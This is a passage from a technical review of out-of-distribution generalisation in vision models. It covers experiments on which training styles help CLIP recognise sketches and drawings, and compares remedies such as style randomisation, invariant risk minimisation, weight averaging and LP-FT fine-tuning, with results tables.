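If CLIP needs drawings in its training data, it matters which ones. A developer who has drawings of 300 kinds of object may hope that CLIP will recognise drawings of other kinds of object, or that clip art and paintings will prepare it for sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested both possibilities in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). *Compositional generalisation* here means recognising a class in a style when the training data included both but never together, such as recognising a sketched lion after training on photographs of lions and sketches of other things.

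They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on captioned ImageNet photographs and added pictures from DomainNet in different combinations. For each test style, they kept the total number of images about the same. They tested on 15 classes, including lion, penguin and pizza, but the network had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Training images besides photographs | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Quick drawing | Sketch |
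|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Other styles, all classes | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Test style, other 330 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Other styles, and test style with other 330 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5 to 30.1 per cent, even though the network never trained on a DomainNet sketch. This is probably because a network that has to match photographs, paintings and clip art of a lion with the same word does better if it relies on cues that all three share, such as the lion's outline. Sketches contain those cues too.

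But variety helped only some styles. It made no difference to paintings, which keep much of the detail of photographs, and hardly any to infographics. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings did little or slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches helped most with clip art. Networks therefore seem to handle a new style better when they have been trained on similar ones, so a large number of styles isn't enough. Even with all the other styles in training, networks did 14 points better if they were also trained on sketches of the test classes.

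### When seeing part of a style does not help

Training on sketches of 330 other classes did not improve accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes. Accuracy was 19.5 per cent with photographs alone and 19.2 per cent with the sketches added. When the training data also included the other styles, adding sketches lowered accuracy slightly, from 30.1 to 28.1 per cent.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the network was using a shortcut. Every sketch in training belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the sketch style itself was evidence against "lion". Based on its training set, the network could make a better guess about a sketched lion by choosing an animal it had seen as a sketch.

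To test this, the researchers replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. The network could learn the style from these sketches without learning to favour any of the wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1 to 36.9 per cent with the other styles present and from 19.2 to 27.1 without them. Ordinary classifiers trained on class labels improved similarly, from 22.2 to 30.1. The new sketches came from a different collection with different classes, which could account for part of the gain. But when the researchers kept the new sketches and added fewer and fewer of the competing classes, accuracy generally rose, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

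This may explain the surprising 2023 result. After Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close matches to the test images, LAION still contained millions of renditions of many other things. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have learned about the style from those images, learned about the classes from photographs, and combined the two. They acknowledge that other factors could have contributed.

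The results were broadly similar with transformers, a different contrastive loss and larger base collections. One exception was that seeing part of the test style helped slightly when CC12M, a collection of about 10 million captioned web images, replaced the ImageNet photographs and the other styles were present. CC12M contains many sketches and clip art images, so its "photographs only" condition included other styles too. In that condition, the model reached 48.3 per cent on sketches, compared with about 20 per cent when trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs.

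Kempf and colleagues also compared CLIP, which learns from captions, with ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures. They report that CLIP was consistently more robust, but neither was consistently more accurate on held-out styles. CLIP was ahead on sketches (30.1 per cent against 27.4) and behind on clip art (27.4 against 30.8) and quick drawings (4.8 against 10.1). This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of images matters more than the use of captions.

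### What happens inside the network

Quick drawings were an extreme case. CLIP classified about half of them correctly when it had trained on quick drawings of the same class, but fewer than 2 per cent when the only quick drawings it had trained on were of other classes. The drawings clearly contain enough information to recognise the class, at least for a network that has trained on that class in that style.

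Kempf and colleagues first blamed the captions. About half of the DomainNet training captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a dog", so training rewarded CLIP for separating doodles from other pictures. With captions that didn't name the style, the embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on unseen classes stayed below 1 per cent.

They then looked at earlier layers. For each class in each style, they estimated how much setting each neuron's output to zero would change the class score, and kept the tenth of neurons in each layer with the largest effect. They linked each of these to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. The result is a *circuit*, a map of the parts of the network that matter most for recognising, say, a sketched dog. If the circuits for sketched and photographed dogs overlap, the network is recognising both in much the same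 way.

Circuits for quick drawings had less in common with those for other styles, with an average similarity of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.268 for the other styles. The features in the middle layers also differed more, even in the network whose final embeddings had moved closer together. Kempf and colleagues conclude that transfer requires shared features and circuits. A network that processes doodles through a separate circuit can learn the doodled classes it trains on, but training on photographs of lions doesn't help it recognize a doodled lion.

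Another analysis supports the same conclusion for styles where transfer works. The researchers broke the final embeddings down into simpler features and compared each class's most important features across styles. The overlap rose by 7 percentage points in the clip art experiment and 4 in the sketch experiment when training included more styles.

These are correlations, and the evidence on circuits comes mainly from one unusual style, quick drawings. They look less like the other images, which could reduce both the circuit overlap and the accuracy. A stronger test would make the network share more circuits across styles without changing the images, then check whether accuracy on unseen quick drawings improves.

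The quick drawings do bear on the dispute about features and heads. Training on neutral captions brought the final embeddings of different styles together but did not help with new classes. At least in this case, aligning the final embeddings was not enough, because the network had already processed the drawings differently in much earlier layers.

### Tests that take pretraining into account

A pretrained network may have already learned the style that researchers hold out, so they can instead sort the test images by how well the network handles them. When Teterwak, Saito and colleagues re-evaluated CLIP-based methods on DomainBed's collections, they measured how closely CLIP's embedding of each image matched the embedding of its class name. They used this to divide the images into DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). The methods that did poorly on DomainBed-OOP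 did very well on DomainBed-IP.

So the high DomainBed scores of these methods come largely from images that CLIP had already learned to connect with the right word. The measurement doesn't fully support the names of the two groups, however. A poor match doesn't prove that CLIP was never trained on similar images, since it may have been trained on them and learned them badly. Teterwak and colleagues found that an image's match with its class name predicted performance better than the presence of similar images in the pretraining data did. Some of the poorly matched group's difficulty also comes from selecting images this way, as it did with ImageNet-A.

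LAION-C, which Fanfei Li and colleagues published in 2025, tests networks on six artificial distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to those trained on collections like LAION. Older tests of damaged images use blur, noise and compression, which are all common on the web. The new distortions were difficult for many current networks, including the multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini. People found them difficult too, and the best networks matched or beat the best human participants.

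That result counts against the idea that large networks can handle only what they have already seen. It doesn't contradict the experiments with LAION-Natural, because a distorted photograph tests something different from a drawing. It also doesn't show that networks now match people's overall ability to generalise, since a distortion can be harder for people for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

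### Where more varied data cannot help

Adding every style to the training set works only if one classifier can be right for all of them. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), this condition holds for the usual image datasets, which helps explain why ERM on pooled data is so hard to beat there. The condition fails when the correct label depends on the domain as well as the image, a form of concept shift they call *posterior drift*.

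Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest possible error rate of a classifier that sees only the image, and $R_{\text{info}}$ the lowest possible error rate of one that also receives information about the domain. Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference $R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{info}}$ is at most the share of images on which the best classifiers of each kind disagree. The difference is at least the same share when each disagreement is weighted by the informed classifier's certainty, from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for complete certainty.

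Suppose that wolf-dog hybrids make up 4 per cent of the test images, half of them from a collection that labels hybrids as dogs and half from one that doesn't. A classifier given only the image must label similar hybrids the same way, so it gets at least half of them wrong, or 2 per cent of the test images. A classifier also given the collection can get them all right. Both limits equal 2 per cent here, and no number of extra photographs would reduce the first classifier's error below that.

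### Multimodal language models on specialised images

Newer systems such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL join an image network to a large language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. They do well on everyday images but can fail on specialised ones. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied images such as medical scans and maps of defects on semiconductor wafers in *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs*.

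In these experiments, a collection counts as "distant" from what the image network has learned if the network's features for the new images differ greatly from those for ImageNet photographs, or if the features for the new images cluster poorly by class. On the closer collections, fine-tuning with one labelled image per class raised accuracy by an average of 18.6 points. On the distant ones the average gain was near zero, with individual results ranging from a loss of 27.5 points to a gain of 36.9.

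This definition combines the problem of unfamiliar images with that of new classes. Pictures of Pokémon, for instance, are familiar to the network, but they count as distant because their official types don't match how it groups them. One labelled example per class is also very little to learn from, so a failure to improve doesn't show that fine-tuning with more labels would fail.

Chen and colleagues' own method casts doubt on their claim that the features needed for the distant tasks are missing altogether. It prompts the model to describe a few labelled images, collects visual traits for each class (such as a ring of defects along the edge of a wafer), and checks which of these traits appear in a new image. Without changing any weights, it had the highest overall accuracy on their distant collections with both LLaVA and Qwen-VL. The language model receives the picture only through the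 image network, so if its descriptions help to tell the classes apart, the image network's output must contain some of the necessary information, even when that information is hard to use for direct classification.

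## Which changes to training narrow the gap, and what they say about its cause

Developers can't collect images in every style or from every hospital and camera, so researchers have also tried to get better transfer from the images they already have. Their methods can help test what causes the gap. If a method changes one thing about training and accuracy on a held-out style rises, what it changed was probably part of the cause. The comparison has to be fair, though, because DomainBed showed that a gain over ERM can easily disappear when ERM gets the same tuning.

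### Randomising the style

*Style randomisation* changes the texture and colours of the training images but keeps their labels. If a street scene can take on the brushwork of any painting, texture and colour no longer predict the labels reliably, so the network should learn to rely more on shape and layout.

A common technique, AdaIN, passes the image through a pretrained network and adjusts each filter's responses. Let $z_c$ be the responses of filter $c$ across the street scene $x$, with mean $\mu_c(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c(x)$, and let $s$ be the painting. The new responses are

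$$z'_c = \sigma_c(s)\,\frac{z_c-\mu_c(x)}{\sigma_c(x)}+\mu_c(s)$$

and a second network turns them back into a picture. Each filter still responds most strongly in the same places, which roughly preserves the outlines, but the average and spread of its responses now match the painting.

Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, tested which design choices matter. They trained networks to segment driving scenes from a video game, assigning every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or sky. They then tested the networks on three collections of real street photographs. They scored each class by dividing the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assigned to it by the number that either assigned to it. The *mean IoU* is the average of these scores as a percentage,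 so a perfect result is 100.

A ResNet-18 trained on the original game images scored 23.1. Repainting each image in a style drawn from 10,000 paintings raised this to 32.5. A pool of 15 styles helped less, even with three repainted versions of each image. When the pool was large, the complexity of the paintings' textures made no difference. The final recipe raised the score to 34.4 by also mixing in original images, using several versions of each image and varying the colours.

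Restyling the game images after paintings also worked better than restyling them after real photographs from the test collections. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from making texture and colour unreliable during training, not from making the test style familiar. But AdaIN copies only crude statistics of a style, so the images restyled after photographs may not have looked much like those photographs.

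Eisenhardt and colleagues then repeated the test with a different segmentation head on a ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S16, a transformer of similar size. The scores are mean IoU.

| Network | Original images | Colour changes only | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.5 | 37.9 | 40.7 |
| DeiT-S16 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 40.0 |

The gain also appears on a transformer, DeiT-S16, but is about half as large. For the ResNet-50, simple colour changes account for over two thirds of the gain. DeiT-S16 is a small network from 2021, so the experiment doesn't show whether style randomisation would help a network already trained on millions of paintings from the web.

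The repainted images contain no new streets or cars, so the game images must already have contained evidence that ordinary training left unused, as accounts of shortcut learning predict. Because the experiment trained the whole network, it can't show how much of the change is in the features and how much is in the head. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results with stylised ImageNet images, a new head alone produced only about a fifth of the shift towards shape, which suggests that most of the change is in the features.

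Randomisation can also remove a cue that the network needs to recognise a class. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that it can make classes distinguished by texture impossible to tell apart. In BREEDS, training on stylised images had already lowered accuracy on new subtypes.

### Penalising cues that change between domains

Style randomisation requires the developer to decide that texture is unreliable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to discover the unreliable cues by comparing training domains. It looks for features on which one head is the best possible head in every domain. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the objective as

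$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R_e(\tilde w\cdot\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in E$$

where $E$ is the set of training domains, $\Phi$ computes the features, $w$ is the head and $R_e$ is the risk in domain $e$. Without the constraint, this is ERM with equal weight on each domain.

In the two training domains of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time. If colour is the only feature, with a value of 1 or −1, the best weight under the usual loss is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ in the first domain and $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ in the second. The constraint that the same weight be best in both domains therefore rules out colour. Shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time in every domain, so its best weight is always about 1.1, which satisfies the constraint.

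The comparison works only if the shortcut varies between the training domains. If colour matched the label 85 per cent of the time in both domains, it would satisfy the constraint as well as shape does. With many features, some combination of unreliable cues can look stable across a few domains by chance. The original guarantee for IRM, which covers linear regression, requires more than $2d$ training domains when the input has $d$ dimensions. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, that means more than 4,096 domains, while PACS provides three training domains. This condition is sufficient, not necessary, so IRM could work with fewer domains, but the usual tests fall far short of what the guarantee requires.

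Classification is also harder for IRM because the reliable cue often determines the label completely. Suppose shape always equals the label $y$, and background is 1 or −1 and usually matches it. A classifier with a weight of 1 on shape and 0.5 on background makes no errors in any training domain. No classifier can have a lower error rate, so this one satisfies IRM's constraint even though it uses the background. If a test image has a background four times as strong and of the wrong sign, its score is $y(1-2) = -y$, so the classifier gets it wrong. Ahuja and colleagues point out that even infinitely many training domains of this kind would not help. They argue that most datasets labelled by people are like this, since people label a cow by its shape whatever the background. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, shape is right only 75 per cent of the time, and IRM can work in cases like that.

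Large networks weaken the penalty that researchers use in practice. Enforcing the exact constraint would require finding the best head in every domain for every candidate set of features. The usual approximation, IRMv1, multiplies the network's scores by a constant $a$ and penalises the squared slope of each domain's loss at $a=1$. If a different $a$ would lower the loss in some domain, the head is not the best one there. With a score of $m$ on the correct side for every image, the slope is

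$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

The penalty is the squared slope, which is 0.07 for a score of 1 but only 0.0000002 for a score of 10. A large network can reach a score of 10 on every training image using colour, shape or memorisation, and the penalty is practically zero whichever it uses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) adds that, for linear models on separable data, the penalty favours large-margin classifiers, which can depend on shortcuts.

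Other work found that IRM can fail even without overfitting. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the linear form of IRM can miss the reliable cue and do worse than ERM on very simple problems, even with unlimited data from each domain. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that appears invariant on almost all the training data but behaves like one trained with ERM in domains only moderately different from the training domains.

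Newer results for IRM are no better. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) again found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to the training domains. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, IRM and two similar methods brought no consistent improvement across three collections when the pretrained layers stayed frozen. IRM scored 95.2 per cent on the held-out photographs of PACS when all layers of a ResNet-18 were fine-tuned, practically the same as ERM.

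Those networks are small. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested another invariance method, domain-adversarial training, on the larger model CLIP. This method trains the features so that a second classifier can't predict which domain an image came from. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while the paper's own method did better by encouraging the features to represent the domain and making only the final decision independent of it. This fits the view that a good representation can contain information about style, as long as the classification head doesn't use it.

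By contrast, Lyou and colleagues report that removing style from the features helps a great deal. Their method pulls all images of a class, in every training style, towards one fixed point, the CLIP embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a dog". With a CLIP transformer, its accuracy averaged 86.3 per cent over five DomainBed collections, compared with 75.7 for a linear probe. When random points replaced the caption embeddings, a ResNet-50 still reached 76.6 per cent on Office-Home, compared with 74.4 for the best earlier method. Random points contain no knowledge about objects, so this gain must come from gathering each class together during training. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, however, accuracy was 58.3 per cent with caption embeddings and only 36.4 with random points. The gains are so much larger than those of other methods that they need independent confirmation.

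IRM's failures are only weak evidence that shortcuts don't cause the gap. Its penalty often fails to remove a shortcut, and many of the datasets may not contain a shortcut whose correlation with the label varies across training domains, which IRM needs in order to detect it.

### Averaging the weights of several networks

Weight averaging combines several sets of weights for the same network into one set, so running the result takes no more compute than running a single network. It doesn't change the training images or the loss.

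Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average along one training run. They fine-tune with ERM and watch the loss on validation images from the training domains. Averaging starts at step $t_s$, when this loss stops improving, and ends at step $t_e$, when it has clearly begun to rise. The final weights are

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

With a ResNet-50, SWAD averaged 66.9 per cent accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets, 3.6 points above the published score for ERM. Part of that gain came from training three times as long on DomainNet, which also helped ERM. ERM averaged 64.2 per cent in Cha and colleagues' own runs, which reduces SWAD's gain to 2.7 points, still a larger gain than DomainBed's other methods achieved.

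Higher ID accuracy does not fully explain SWAD's gain in OOD accuracy. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, raised ID accuracy from 96.6 to 97.6 per cent but lowered OOD accuracy from 85.3 to 83.8 per cent. SWAD reached a similar ID accuracy of 97.7 per cent and raised OOD accuracy to 87.1 per cent.

Cha and colleagues explain the gain by *flat minima*. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little. For example, a network with one weight might have a training loss near zero between −1 and 1 and high elsewhere. ERM could leave the weight anywhere in this range, such as at −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 at three different steps. If the loss on a new style is low between −1.3 and 0.7, the network fails with a weight of 0.9 but works with the average of the three values, about 0.07. Cha and colleagues plotted the loss around their networks and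 found ERM solutions near the edges of flat regions and averaged ones near the centre.

They also prove that the loss on a new domain is at most the worst training loss among nearby weights, plus terms for the difference between domains and for limited data. Like the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, this bound is too loose to predict accuracy when the domains differ as much as photographs and sketches.

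One of their experiments also fits this explanation poorly. SAM, a training method that seeks flat minima directly, averaged 64.5 per cent, compared with 63.3 for ERM. But adding SWAD to SAM gave only 65.5, less than the 66.9 for SWAD with ERM. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM keeps the weights too similar during training, so averaging them helps less.

That suspicion points to a second explanation, which *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) develops. Its method, DiWA, averages networks from separate training runs. If the weights are close enough for the averaged network to behave like the average of $M$ networks' outputs, its expected squared error is roughly

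$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

The bias is the error that the runs have in common, the variance measures how much one run differs from another, and the covariance measures how much the errors of two runs vary together. Averaging helps more when the networks make different mistakes, because the covariance is then lower. If the variance is 4, for example, averaging 20 networks reduces the combined variance and covariance terms to 1.15 when the covariance is 1, but only to 3.05 when it is 3.

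The paper links variance to images unlike those in training, and bias to changes in the relation between a cue and the label. On this account, averaging should help with an unfamiliar style but not with the reversed colours of Colored MNIST, where every run makes the same mistake. The success of averaging on DomainBed then suggests that part of the error there comes from chance differences between training runs. The improvement from combining 20 networks on Camelyon17 suggests the same for that dataset. The flatness and variety explanations are compatible, because averaging different solutions around a flat region also gives a solution near its centre.

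### Fine-tuning without distorting the features

Another possible cause of the gap is that a pretrained network may start with features that work on drawings and lose them while learning the final task from photographs. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion* and prove that it happens in a two-layer linear network.

In a small example of the mechanism, each input has a photograph part $x_1$ and a drawing part $x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1+x_2$. The pretrained network computes one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, and the head multiplies it by $v$. All the training images are photographs, so $x_2=0$. A linear probe changes only $v$ and learns $v=1$, which also gives the correct output for drawings.

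Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together but leaves $b_2$ fixed, because $b_2$ has no effect on photographs. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2-b_1^2$ constant. If the head starts at zero, training ends at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. Their product is 1, so the output for photographs is correct, but the output for drawings is $0.79x_2$, about a fifth too small. If the head starts at 3, the final output for drawings is nearly three times the correct size. Stopping early doesn't help, because the outputs for photographs and drawings are never both correct at the same point in training.

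The error comes from starting with a badly chosen head. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend *LP-FT*, which first fits a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, the probe already fits the photographs perfectly, so fine-tuning doesn't change $b_1$.

They compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained either with CLIP or without labels. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy and then out-of-distribution accuracy, in per cent.

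| Training and test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| Satellite images, new continents | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to its reproduction CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
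| Average over all the tests | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

On average, fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than a probe on familiar images and 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. It trailed the probe most on DomainNet, by 24 points, and by much less on new subtypes. Fine-tuning did better than the probe on CIFAR-10.1, whose images closely resemble the old ones. This pattern fits the theory, which predicts that fine-tuning will do worse when the features are good and the shift is large.

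The direct evidence for distortion is more mixed. In theory, fine-tuning should move the features of training images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On LIVING-17, it moved them by average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167, respectively, a small difference in the predicted direction. The simple example doesn't capture this movement in the features of unfamiliar images because it keeps $b_2$ fixed. LP-FT moved both sets of features about twenty times less.

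These results seem to conflict with those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on three styles made a ResNet-50's features more useful for a fourth. The training images may explain the difference, because fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons rewards features that work across styles, while fine-tuning on sketches alone does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues also started from ordinary ImageNet features, which left more room for improvement.

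LP-FT doesn't always make fine-tuning work in newer networks. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that it is generally ineffective for large pretrained transformers when the new task has few labelled images. Updating all the layers often lowered performance noticeably, even when the head was fitted first.

A developer can also undo some of the damage afterwards. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes WiSE-FT, which mixes the weights $\theta_0$ of zero-shot CLIP with the weights $\theta_1$ of the fine-tuned network:

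$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the mixture does better than the fine-tuned network under distribution shift and keeps high accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Weight averaging serves a different purpose here, which is to recover what the network could do before fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) still compares against WiSE-FT on ImageNet and reports that its own method improves on others that, like WiSE-FT, leave CLIP's text network unchanged.

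### How much the remedies add to CLIP

*SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) lists accuracies, in per cent, for the CLIP transformer ViT-B/16 on held-out domains. MIRO keeps the fine-tuned features close to the pretrained ones. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with zero-shot CLIP's and also changes the loss. SHED, the paper's own method, subtracts each style's average embedding before comparing images with captions.

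| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 | 70.2 |
| ERM | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 76.7 |
| MIRO | 95.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| SHED | 97.6 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 79.4 |

Most of ERM's advantage over zero-shot CLIP comes from TerraIncognita, the camera-trap collection. On the other four collections, fine-tuning adds only about 1.2 points on average. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights seems to help further, but CLIPood also changes the loss, which may explain some of its lead over ERM. On TerraIncognita, CLIPood does slightly worse than ERM.

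The ERM baseline again differs between papers. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives the same scores for zero-shot CLIP as Gan and Wei, but its ERM average is only 72.2, which is 4.5 points below theirs. MIRO beats the lower baseline but loses to the higher one. The difference between the baselines is also larger than any method's lead over the higher one in the table. It may be due to the head. Gan and Wei's set-up keeps the caption embeddings as a fixed head, and if their ERM runs did so too, Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts less distortion than with a random head.

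The 2025 comparison also lists SWAD at 68.9, apparently with a similar transformer. This is below both ERM and zero-shot CLIP, so SWAD's advantage with a ResNet-50 doesn't show that it helps current networks. Lyou and colleagues likewise found that on strong pretrained networks, including Swin and DINOv2, several other earlier methods lost almost all of their lead over a linear probe or fell behind it.

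PACS is now too easy to show which changes to training help. Zhu and colleagues fitted linear heads to frozen CLIP features and reached an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent on held-out styles with ViT-B/16 and 98.6 per cent with the larger ViT-L/14. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, describes PACS and VLCS as nearly saturated. Harder tests still leave room for improvement. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* found that on the images least like CLIP's training data, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

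### Data, features and head

Style randomisation and adding real drawings and paintings both change the training data, and so change which cues predict the labels. The features and the head then adapt to the new data.

IRM, domain-adversarial training and Lyou and colleagues' method act mainly on the features and are meant to make them independent of the domain. Bonsai and joining separately trained networks instead make the features more varied. DARE and last-layer retraining change only the head. Subtracting each style's average embedding is closely related to DARE, and in Gan and Wei's experiments it raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on DomainNet from 57.5 to 60.0 per cent without any training.

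Weight averaging changes the features and the head together, so its gains can't be attributed to either alone. LP-FT also trains both, but it starts with a better head to protect the features. Its success shows that a poor head can damage good features during training, so a network whose features look too narrow after fine-tuning may have had better ones before.
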